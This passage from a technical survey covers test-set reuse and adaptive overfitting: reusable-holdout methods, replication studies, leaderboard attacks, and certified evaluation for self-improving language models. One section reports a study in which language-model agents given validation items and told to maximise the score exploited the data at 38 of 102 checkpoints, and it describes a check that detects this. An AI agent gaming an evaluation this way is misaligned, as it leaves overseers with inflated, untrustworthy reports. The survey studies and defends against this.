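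Privacy prevents overfitting by limiting how much replacing one test item can change the developer's final model. If a new item had replaced item 17, the resulting model would never have been fitted to item 17, so on average it would get that item right as often as its population accuracy implies. The actual final model gets item 17 right at most e^ε times as often. The same applies to every item, so on average the final model's score is at most e^ε times its population accuracy, whatever the developer did with the answers.

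In Thresholdout, the total ε is 2B/(nσ), where B is the number of test scores the program may release, n is the number of test items and σ is the noise scale. It doesn't depend on how many models the developer tries. With 10,000 items, σ of one percentage point and a budget of five scores, ε is 0.1, so a model that guesses at random between two answers can average at most 55.3% on the test set. Dwork and colleagues also prove a stronger result that holds for every answer at once and allows the number of models to grow exponentially with n, as long as few of them overfit the training set. Their SparseValidate variant returns only yes or no, and its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers instead of adding noise.

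One experiment tested Thresholdout on random data, with 10,000 training items, 10,000 test items and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. The simulated analyst selected attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With ordinary reuse of the test set, the classifier's measured accuracy averaged more than 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In another experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak signal that allowed an accuracy of at most about 61%, and an analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

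Dwork and colleagues say that the threshold and noise in these experiments were smaller than their proof requires. De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, call the published plots "an idealized illustration". They point out that the theoretical bound on the probability of an error is no better than 1 at this sample size, and that the results depend on a data-preparation step in the code that Dwork and colleagues don't discuss in their paper.

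They also calculated that the proof needs 3.7 million test items for ten models, a budget of one and an error of at most 5 points with 90% probability. (They print the error as 0.5, but their arithmetic uses 0.05.) Ten fresh test sets would give the same assurance with about 10,600 items in total. By the same formulas, Thresholdout with a budget of one needs less data than fresh test sets only when there are more than about 3,000 models, which requires about 7 million items.

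Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) reports that the Ladder is more accurate than its own method for competition leaderboards.

### Checking a guessed interval

Rogers and colleagues studied the simpler method of adding noise to every score. They tightened the known bounds but still found an advantage over fresh test sets only when both the data set and the number of rounds were large. A better proof could improve their bound only to a limited extent, because an attack they devised produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of it on 5,000 items, even after 50,000 queries.

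Instead of trying to predict the error in advance, Guess and Check sets aside part of the data to check each estimate. Any method, even one without a proof, can use the rest to propose an estimate and a half-width for each query. If the estimate is close enough to the answer on the checking data for the proposed interval to be safe, the program releases the interval unchanged. Otherwise it releases a rounded answer from the checking data with the same half-width and records a failure. Each failure reveals something about the checking data and multiplies the number of possible histories, so later checks have to be stricter. With the stated probability, all the released intervals are correct at once, whatever the analyst does.

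In simulations, Guess and Check answered more queries than fresh test sets did once there were about 2,000 items, and roughly a hundred times as many as the best worst-case bounds allowed. In a run with 30,000 items, it answered 40,000 queries with only four failures, while the half-width grew from 6 points to 17. However, only about 200 of those queries used earlier answers, and an analyst who used them more often would cause more failures and wider intervals.

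De Stefani and Upfal tried to estimate the risk from the data instead. Their program, RadaBound, assigns a random coin flip to each test item and measures how closely any of the models so far matches the flips. This quantity, the *Rademacher complexity*, is high for a varied collection of models and low for near-copies. The program converts it into a bound on the error of every score and stops answering when the bound exceeds the permitted error. In experiments with 4,000 test items, it always stopped before the actual error exceeded the permitted error. De Stefani and Upfal contrast this test set size with the 3.7 million items for Thresholdout.

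But the bound can fail when developers see exact scores. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 random guessers on 4,000 two-choice items, reverses the answers of those below 50%, and takes a majority vote. The vote scores about 65.5%, 15.5 points above its true accuracy. RadaBound would still certify the score to within 10 points, because random guessers match the coin flips no better than any other 1,000 unrelated models, and adding the vote to the collection barely changes the match. The proof uses only the fact that the earlier scores were close to the true accuracies, while the developer also uses their exact values. The comparison with Thresholdout is therefore between Thresholdout's bound, which is loose but valid, and RadaBound's, which this developer can break.

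### Yes-or-no answers at benchmark size

Two methods from 2026 give useful guarantees with test sets of a few thousand items. Both reveal even less about the test set than the Ladder does, and both put a tighter bound on the number of possible histories.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tell the developer only whether each model beat the best so far. The history up to the j-th improvement can then be reconstructed from when the improvements happened. The first model always counts as an improvement, so with 50 models there are at most C(49, j − 1) possible histories, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the seventh improvement that is about 14 million. On 5,000 items, the simultaneous 95% intervals have half-widths from 2.4 points for the first improvement to 4.7 points for the seventh. If the developer saw exact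 scores, the half-width for the last of 50 models would be 20.5 points. Using the binomial distribution can narrow the intervals by up to half when accuracy is far from 50%. The intervals cover only the models that set a new best, and the organiser has to end the test after the seventh improvement.

Bertran and colleagues had language-model agents develop models on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Agents that received only yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, which suggests that they rarely needed to know how much a model had improved.

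*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) applies the same idea to systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the system proposes up to K changes and learns only which one, if any, the evaluator accepted. If p changes were accepted before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories. The paper's method, REUSE, divides the permitted error among these histories, reserving more for early rounds, and tests each change with an exact paired test.

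The experiment used a forest-type classification task, with 30 runs at each test-set size. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with eight proposals per round. An accepted change counted as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate items.

| Rule for accepting changes | False changes, 2,000 items | False changes, 10,000 items | Final gain in points, 2,000 items | Final gain in points, 10,000 items |
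|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 | 71 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Uncorrected 5% test | 4 | 3 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 proposals | 0 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 0 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

REUSE did much better than Bonferroni's correction on the small test set, mainly because it gives each proposal in its first round an error level of about 0.0016, 50 times Bonferroni's, and the largest improvements tend to come early. The results don't show that a correction for adaptive choice was necessary here, since Bonferroni's correction doesn't account for it and also accepted no false changes. Accepting the highest score did little damage to the final system, because the real gains far outweighed the false ones.

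The guarantee makes small improvements harder to detect as a run continues. If two versions disagree on 10% of 10,000 items, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.2 points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the improvement must be about 3.1 points to be detected as reliably. On 2,000 items, the figures are 2.7 and 6.9 points. A test set of this size would soon stop being useful for a mature system that improves by half a point at a time.

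### Leaderboards with more than one ranking

The Ladder reveals little because few models set a new record. Many current benchmarks score tasks such as mathematics, coding and safety separately, so a model can be the best at one task, or at some combination of tasks, without being the best overall. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* how much this weakens the protection. They consider a leaderboard that must track the best model to a fixed accuracy under every weighting of the tasks. For a fixed number of tasks, the required test set size grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k, as it does when every query must be answered accurately.

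They also attacked recorded results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker chose two models with different strengths and submitted thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one model or the other. A final router then sent each question to the model chosen by most of the routers that the leaderboard had shown to be good. No final router ranked first on separate items. On the reused items, the final router ranked first in 49% of trials on average when the leaderboard published only an overall score, and only for new records. The figure was 95% when the leaderboard also published the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had dominated on all tasks. On HELM Lite, which has ten tasks, it rose from 0.8% to 99.2%.

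Publishing only records isn't enough without a margin, as the 49% also shows. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point reduced false winners from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with task scores. Larger margins reduced them further but began to hide real progress. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions designed to exploit the leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

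### Who holds the answers and who submits

All these methods require someone to keep the answers secret, follow the procedure and release only its output. They can't protect a benchmark whose answers anyone can download. A company that tests its own models has to keep its developers away from the item-level results. Bertran and colleagues enforced this separation in software by keeping the validation items out of the agents' workspace and answering queries through a single program. When they gave agents access to the items and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

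They also offer a check for when the test items may not have stayed secret. One agent summarises the winning strategy in a few dozen tokens (words or parts of words), and another rebuilds the model from only that summary and the training data. The rebuilt model usually keeps a genuine improvement but loses an advantage that depends on particular test items, because the summary is too short to contain it. In their experiments, the check flagged every checkpoint that had exploited the validation data and cleared 91% of those that had not.

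A team with several accounts can get around a Ladder that tracks each account separately. In the self-adjusting version, the first submission from every account receives an exact score, so 1,000 accounts provide the 1,000 scores needed for a majority vote. Blum and Hardt reply that competitions usually forbid multiple accounts. They also describe a stricter version with one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, so that a submission has to clearly beat the current holder of a place, whichever account it comes from. This prevents the attack, but it publishes more, and the union bound has to cover the combined history of all the places. For ten places, 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, the guaranteed margin widens from 16 points to about 35. Giving each honest team its own Ladder has the same effect on the margin if the teams can read one another's scores.

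## What re-collected test sets showed

Researchers have measured how far years of ordinary test-set reuse have inflated real scores, which worst-case attacks don't show. They scored existing models on new items collected in the same way as the old ones, and compared scores that competitors could see with scores they couldn't.

A lower score on new items can have several causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference into three parts:

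old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on the old population) + (accuracy on the old population − accuracy on the new population) + (accuracy on the new population − new score).

Reuse affects only the first part, which also includes sampling error from the original test set. The middle part appears if the new items are harder. The last part is ordinary sampling error, because nobody chose a model using the new items. One model's scores can't separate the first two parts, but the pattern across many models can help. Harder items lower every model's score, while reuse should have inflated the scores of later, higher-scoring models most, since their developers had more earlier scores to learn from.

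### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to confirm the labels, as ImageNet's creators had done. They then used both the old and new images to test models from about a decade of research.

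Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than the one point or so that chance could explain with 10,000 items. The rankings barely changed. The best ImageNet model fell to third place and the fourth-best rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

Models that were more accurate on the original test sets also lost less accuracy on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a model that led another by one point on the old images typically led by 1.69 points on the new ones. On ImageNet, it led by 1.11 points. If later models owed their lead to fitting the old images, that lead should have shrunk on the new ones, and Recht and colleagues conclude that test set reuse is an unlikely explanation for the drops in accuracy.

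Slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because harder images alone can produce them. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues describe, each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(skill − difficulty). If difficulties are normally distributed and every image becomes harder by the same amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the normal scale. This scale replaces an accuracy a with the z for which Φ(z) = a. An equal shift in z lowers accuracy by many more percentage points for a classifier near 85% than for one near 98%. The last column below gives some of the reported accuracies on this scale.

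| Model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Drop on the normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

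On CIFAR-10 the shifts are nearly equal across models, as they would be if the new images were uniformly harder and reuse had inflated no model's score more than another's. On ImageNet the shift grows slightly with accuracy. If reuse caused all of that growth, it would account for about one point of the best models' scores. The growth could also occur because the new images vary more in difficulty than the old ones.

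The general drop depends heavily on how the labels are checked. For their main ImageNet set, Recht and colleagues matched the new photographs to the old ones by the share of workers who agreed that each image showed the named object. Average accuracy on this set was 11.8 points lower than on the old images. When they sampled from photographs that at least 70% of workers had accepted, the drop was 3.2 points. With the most widely accepted photographs, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old images.

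Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. About ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured acceptance rates were noisy. The pool of new candidates also contained more doubtful photographs than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. A new photograph with a high measured rate was therefore more likely than an old one to be a doubtful photograph whose rate was too high by chance. In the original measurements, the average rate was 71% for the old photographs and 73% for the new ones. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, the averages were 85.2% for the old and 80.7% for the new.

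Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop unexplained and gave a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09. Engstrom and colleagues list reuse and further differences between the annotators among the possible causes of the remainder. Recht and colleagues had already acknowledged that reuse might have inflated all models' accuracy by about the same amount. Given the corrected figures, such inflation could be a few points at most, unless some other difference made the new photographs easier.

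### The lost MNIST digits

Measuring an inflation that all models share requires new items from the original population. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1994, comes close to providing them. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt the full test set from the original handwriting archive. To check the reconstruction, they tested a neural network on the official 10,000 images and on their own versions of them. Its error rates were 0.82% and 0.81%. On the 50,000 images that nobody had used, its error rate was 1.08%.

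| Method | Error, original 10,000 | Error, unused 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The error rate rose for all ten models in the study, by 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points. These were relative increases of 8% to 43%, and they did not grow steadily from older methods to newer ones. Two pairs of adjacent models in the ranking swapped places, and the best model stayed first.

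For four of the ten models, the error rate on the unused digits lies outside the ordinary 95% interval from the original 10,000. If the intervals were valid, fewer than one model in ten would do so on average. This doesn't prove reuse was the cause, because all ten models were tested on the same digits, and a slightly easy sample would affect them all. The original sample also contains less information than 10,000 independent digits would, because only 48 people wrote 4,999 of its digits.

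Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable rankings to pairing. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The first misclassifies 40 digits that the second gets right, and the reverse happens on 10. This difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 4,545 comparisons. But correcting for just 50 experiments widens the interval for the first classifier's error rate to 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the second's 1.7%. The calculation shows why rankings can stay reliable when absolute scores don't, but it assumes the comparisons were fixed in advance, so it doesn't guarantee the rankings when comparisons are chosen based on earlier results.

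### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the difficulty of recreating a population, because Kaggle usually splits one test set at random into public and private parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these competitions, 34 used plain accuracy as the score.

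In 33 of the 34 competitions, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. The exception was a competition that didn't split its data randomly. The most popular competition drew 35,247 submissions on 249,344 public items, and public and private scores stayed close even among the top 10% of submissions. On a two-class test set of the same size, a majority vote of 35,247 random guessers would score nearly 12 points too high. In another of the four largest competitions, the public scores of the top 10% were too high by about a point, and in a third competition they were too low by a similar amount.

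Five competitions had larger average gaps. One had the non-random split, three had public or private parts of only 90 to 209 items, and the fifth had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Based on all the accuracy competitions, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, but they note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

A more sensitive test did find signs of reuse. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap between public and private accuracy at least as large as the real one. Most of the largest competitions had more improbable gaps than expected from random splits. The excess was greatest among the top 10% of submissions and smallest among each team's first submission, as adaptive choice would produce. Selecting the top 10% by public score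 also explains part of this pattern, because it favours submissions that were lucky on the public items. Submissions to one competition also share a single split and often resemble one another, so improbable gaps cluster.

Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank. When many teams have nearly equal scores, chance alone can move them many places, so a reshuffled leaderboard is poor evidence of overfitting.

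### What a small drift does to an interval

Inflating a score by less than a point rarely misleads anyone about which methods work, but it can greatly reduce a confidence interval's coverage. For a model at 80% accuracy on 10,000 items, the ordinary 95% interval is ±0.8 points. If reusing the test set raises the score by 0.4 points on average and leaves its spread unchanged, coverage falls to 83%. With an increase of 0.8 points, it falls to 48%. On ImageNet's 50,000 images, the interval is only about ±0.4 points, so an inflation of one point would leave almost no coverage.

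The replication studies could not have detected biases this small. On ImageNet, the uncertainty in the corrected drop alone is ±1.5 points, several times the half-width of the interval in question. The Kaggle averages combine thousands of submissions, many from teams that barely used the feedback, so the average gap could be near zero even if the one model a team selected after 200 attempts had a substantial bias.

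### Why the drift was small

Several explanations have some support. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models, which makes any one of them less likely to fit the test items by luck. They measured this similarity only for image classifiers and leave open whether the same holds for other tasks.

Feldman and colleagues point to the number of classes, since inflating a score takes more attempts when each item has many plausible labels. A follow-up, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), works out how the largest possible bias depends on the number of classes. This explanation fits ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, better than MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten each. It also can't explain the whole pattern, because the gaps were mostly small in the forty Kaggle competitions scored by AUC, which is normally a measure for two-class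 problems.

Developers may also use only part of the feedback. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) describe a developer's knowledge as a state that each new score updates, while the influence of older scores shrinks by a factor λ per round. With λ = 0.9, a score from 50 rounds ago keeps 0.5% of its weight. If the developer's memory has limited precision, only a fixed number of recent scores can affect the next model, and with a suitable way of answering, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They prove a similar result, using noisy scores, for developers who hold on to early impressions. The protection disappears as λ approaches 1, and it doesn't cover a majority vote, which gives every old score equal weight. Zrnic and Hardt show that some standard optimisation methods fit their description, but they didn't measure whether people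 do.

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they build on new records and ignore everything else. Bertran and colleagues' agents did well with yes-or-no feedback. This result supports the suggestion indirectly, but it doesn't show that developers who see exact scores ignore the extra information.

Bertran and colleagues favour a related explanation, that successful methods consist of a few familiar choices. An agent rebuilt their record-setting models from summaries of at most 32 tokens, and in 38 of 41 cases the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. The support for this explanation comes from the experiments, because the formal bound is loose even for such short summaries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 items, it gives a half-width of 19.6 points.

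Recht and colleagues found little evidence in their data to favour one explanation over another, and Mania and colleagues expect that several are true.

### Leaked items and private variants

For language models, a drop on new items is harder to interpret. The image classifiers of 2019 mostly learned from a fixed training set, while a language model learns from a large share of the public internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. Such a leak can inflate even the first score anyone obtains, whereas adaptive reuse needs no leak but only has an effect from the second model onward. A newly written version of a benchmark removes both kinds of inflation, so we can't tell from the size of the drop how much each contributed.

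Leaked test questions and adaptation to test scores also need different remedies. Questions written after a model's training data was collected can't have leaked into that data, but developers can start adapting to them as soon as they see a score. The Ladder and similar methods limit adaptation but don't help when a model has memorised the answers. Bertran and colleagues say their own guarantee has this weakness. They barred their agents from using pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, and point out that the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. They still regard data newer than the agent's training as the more direct test.

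Selective reporting adds a third kind of inflation. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two unnamed models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies could test several private variants there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Independence is more plausible here than on a shared test set, because different variants receive different votes. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the selection by widening the winner's interval from ±1.96 to ±3.1 standard errors, but it requires that the variants be fixed in advance, and readers can't apply it unless the company discloses how many it tested.

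The same study estimates that training on additional data from the Arena can raise a model's result on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. This gain doesn't require leaked test items or repeated scoring. The model may have improved at the kind of question Arena users ask, in which case an interval for accuracy on such questions would still be valid.

### Automated research agents

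Over about a decade, researchers published hundreds of ImageNet results and probably ran thousands of unpublished trials. An automated agent can query a validation set hundreds of times in a single run. Human developers forget old scores and reuse familiar recipes, which may have limited overfitting to the test set. Because this protection depends on how developers work, it may not extend to a program that tries whatever raises the score.

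The largest tests so far are reassuring. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that could see exact scores worked for up to several hundred rounds on each of eight tasks, and their scores on the validation set stayed close to their scores on separate data throughout. The validation sets for the classification tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 items. The agents had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches. In the runs with yes-or-no feedback, the two scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points on the five classification tasks, within the calculated intervals.

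In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated earlier reports that research agents get worse when they search for longer. They ran agents on 30 past Kaggle competitions and measured the share of human entries that an agent would have beaten. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, the average share was 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden items, the average rose from 71.8% to 76.0%. Choosing the final model by the score that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by scores on unused items.

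Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, more than overfitting, caused the earlier decline. Their comparison tests whether the search still picks good models, which doesn't require accurate scores. If reuse had inflated every leading candidate's score by two points, the search would still have picked the same model. The researchers also warn that true overfitting may appear as agents receive more computing power.

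Small evaluation sets give less protection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimisation run that raised an agent's pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. It treats the agreement as evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is a net of two cases. Even if no case got worse, two equally good versions that differed on two cases would split them 2–0 half the time. *MAGNET* (2026) presents an automated training loop that uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, select models and decide when to stop, and recommends a separate test set for the final report.

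*cua-speedrun* (2026) shows how closely a search can fit a small sample. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It tried 34 methods and could see the validation error, which was based on six models. That error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00. The 4.00 is uncertain because it comes from a single model, but the validation error of 0.01 was clearly no guide to the error on new models. The relevant sample was the six models rather than the 107 tasks, and 34 attempts were enough to overfit it.

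## Score on this test set or accuracy on new cases

The replication studies compared models' scores on existing test items with their accuracy on new ones. These two quantities also need different confidence intervals when an evaluator has scored a model on only part of a test set. Uncertainty about the full-test-set score comes only from the unscored items, so its interval can shrink to zero width as the evaluator scores them. Population accuracy remains uncertain even after the evaluator has scored every item.

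### After 500 of 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator scores a model on a 1,000-item test set in random order, and the model answers 400 of the first 500 items correctly. Its score on the full test set must be between 40% and 90%, because 400 answers are already right and 100 are already wrong, but its population accuracy has no such limits.

The table continues the example with a model that stays at 80%. All the intervals have 95% coverage for any number of looks and come from bets spread evenly over all possible values.

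| Items read | Right so far | Full-test-set score | Population accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 75.2% to 84.1% | 73.3% to 85.7% |
| 900 | 720 | 78.3% to 81.4% | 75.0% to 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 800 | exactly 80% | 75.2% to 84.3% |

After the last item, the interval for the full-test-set score has zero width, but the interval for population accuracy is still 9 points wide. Only more items from the population can narrow it further. *CELEUS* warns that an evaluator may therefore run out of items before reaching the desired precision for population accuracy.

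### Drawing items without replacement

The intervals for the full-test-set score use a method from *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). Each item comes up only once, so every answer also gives information about the remaining items. Suppose the claim is that the model would get 700 of the 1,000 items right. If it gets 400 of the first 500 right, only 300 of the other 500 can be right under the claim, so fair odds on the next item are now based on a 60% chance of a right answer instead of 70%. If the model continues at 80%, a gambler betting against the claim wins money faster and faster, until the 701st right answer makes the claim impossible.

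For a single look at n of N items, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give a version of Hoeffding's half-width:

ε = √(ln(2/α)/2) / (√n + Aₙ/√n), where Aₙ = Σ (i − 1)/(N − i + 1) for i from 1 to n.

When Aₙ = 0, this is the ordinary formula. The interval's centre is a weighted estimate that can differ slightly from the plain average. On a test set of 1,000 items, the correction hardly matters after 100 items, where it reduces the half-width from 13.6 to 12.9 points. After 500 items, it reduces the half-width from 6.1 to 4.4 points. The formula still gives ±0.6 points at the last item, so an evaluator should combine it with the limits that are certain, which by then allow only one value.

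Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat the items and the model's answers as fixed and only the order of the items as random, so they don't need to assume anything about where the items came from. An interval for population accuracy relies instead on the original random draw of the items, which happened once, when someone assembled the test set.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also treat a benchmark as a finite population. They use earlier models' results to choose informative questions, and report needing up to five times fewer answers than random selection for an interval of the same width. This reduction doesn't apply to population accuracy, because choosing better among the benchmark's questions can't show how the model would do on others.

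### The "true" error in a race

In Maron and Moore's races, the "true" error is the average over all N test cases, so it corresponds to the full-test-set score. But their formula assumes that each case is drawn independently from the N cases, so the same case could come up twice. With 972 such draws from 972 cases, a race would miss about 37% of the cases.

The formula remains valid if no case is drawn twice. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his inequality also holds for sampling without replacement. However, the interval is wider than necessary near the end of the test set. In the protein race, which started with 95 models, the corrected half-width at the last case is 9.3 points, although by then the evaluator knows every surviving model's average on the test set exactly. Sixty models were still running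 at the end, and someone who only wanted the best model on those 4,965 cases could have compared their totals.

### A fresh order for models tuned on the same items

The guarantee for the full-test-set score comes from the order of the items, so it can hold even when developers choose models adaptively. Suppose developers have studied every earlier score and built a new model to do well on exactly these items. Once the model is fixed, its full-test-set score is fixed too, even if nobody has calculated it yet. If the evaluator then reshuffles the items, the first 500 are a random sample of the 1,000, however the developers built the model.

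This guarantee covers only the score on the full test set. For example, the majority vote of 400 random guessers scores about 56.3% on the 10,000 items it was fitted to. An evaluator who shuffles those items and reads 5,000 will typically get an interval of about 54.9% to 57.7%. That interval is correct for the full-test-set score, but the vote's population accuracy is 50%. Shuffling doesn't remove the vote's dependence on the items, so any claim about accuracy on new cases still needs fresh items or limited feedback.

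The evaluator has to draw a random order for the test items after the models are fixed. Suppose a developer sees the results on the first 500 items and builds a model that has memorised those answers and gets 80% of the others right. Its score on the full test set is 90%. If the evaluator reuses the old order, the model gets all of the first 500 items right, and the 95% interval runs from 98.7% to 100%. With a new order, the model would get about 450 of the first 500 right.

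### How BranchCert decides a round

Wang and colleagues apply this idea to programs that improve themselves. In each round, a program proposes edited copies of itself as candidates. BranchCert, their method, compares these candidates with the version now in use, the *parent*, on a fixed set of tasks. A candidate qualifies if it meets a requirement on every group of tasks, for example a gain of at least 2 points in mathematics and a loss of at most 2 points in general knowledge. The round ends with one of three verdicts:

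- *Accept*: a named candidate qualifies.
- *None better*: no candidate qualifies.
- *Undecided*: the budget ran out first, so the parent stays.

Scoring every candidate on every task would fill a complete table of scores, and the verdicts refer to that table. BranchCert tries to reach the same verdict from part of it:

1. Before the round, predict the score difference between each candidate and the parent on every task.
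2. Draw a random order for each group of tasks. All candidates follow the same order.
3. Run a candidate on its next task. Run the parent on that task too, unless its score is already available, and reuse that score for all the other candidates.
4. Update a confidence sequence for the candidate's total difference from the parent, and combine it with the certain limits.
5. Stop when one candidate clearly qualifies, when every candidate clearly fails, or when the budget runs out.

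Each of the two definite verdicts gets half of the permitted error. With eight candidates, a false acceptance could involve any of them, so the union bound has to cover eight chances of error. A false "none better" requires wrongly excluding a particular qualifying candidate, which can happen only through one of the groups of tasks, so the bound has to cover just one chance per group. With two groups and α = 0.05, a betting account must therefore reach 8/0.025 = 320 to count towards accepting a candidate, but only 2/0.025 = 80 to exclude one.

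The predictions reduce the number of tasks needed. If the parent failed a task that three of four earlier programs solved, BranchCert predicts a gain of about 0.75 on that task. The sum of all the predictions is known before the round starts, so the evaluator only has to estimate the sum of the prediction errors. The smaller these errors are, the more effective the bets. If the predictions are bad, the evaluator will need more runs, but the verdict is still valid as long as nobody changes the predictions after drawing the order.

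### Six conditions

The theorem behind BranchCert requires the following:

1. The predictions, the possible range of each difference and the betting weights depend only on scores from before the round. The evaluator draws the order afterwards, uniformly at random.
2. A program's score on a task doesn't depend on the reading order, for example through the other tasks processed in the same batch.
3. Every stated range contains the true difference. If a stored parent score says that the parent solved a task, a candidate can only tie or lose there, so the stored score must still be correct.
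4. Parent scores obtained during the round may tighten the certain limits, but they don't change the bets.
5. Every score is 0 or 1.
6. The error levels of all the rounds add up to at most α.

The third condition is easy to break with language models because they may answer differently when run again. Wang and colleagues reran one round and used parent scores from the earlier run as the stored values. About 50 of the stored scores that mattered were out of date. On each of two new tables, a built-in check stopped 255 of 256 runs before they produced a verdict. When they allowed the full range from −1 to +1 for the outdated scores, every run produced a correct verdict.

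Even when all six conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the answers the programs gave in that run. In reruns of the same round, one candidate that had narrowly qualified in the original table fell below the requirement in both new complete tables.

### Six self-improvement loops

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt (the standing instructions given before each task). The experiment ran six loops of eight rounds, with eight candidate prompts per round. Each round used 1,500 mathematics problems and 1,500 general-knowledge questions, and each round's complete table had 27,000 scores. Wang and colleagues recorded every complete table, then replayed each round in eight random orders to see how soon BranchCert would have stopped.

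They also built 24 rounds from published results on HELM Lite, using the ten models closest in accuracy to the parent as candidates. The table gives the share of scores each method read at α = 0.05.

| Method | Read, six loops | Read, HELM Lite | Wrong verdicts, HELM Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain limits only | 39.9% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Random order, no predictions | 23.2% | 38.2% | 0.5% |
| Random order with predictions | 19.4% | 37.8% | 0.3% |
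| Fixed order, no predictions | not tested | 27.7% | 20.8% |

None of the 384 replays on the six loops gave a wrong verdict. Part of the saving comes from sharing the parent's scores. If those scores had to be read again for each candidate, the full method would use 27.0% of the table instead of 19.4%. The predictions helped more as results accumulated, and over the last four rounds they reduced the number of scores read by 22%.

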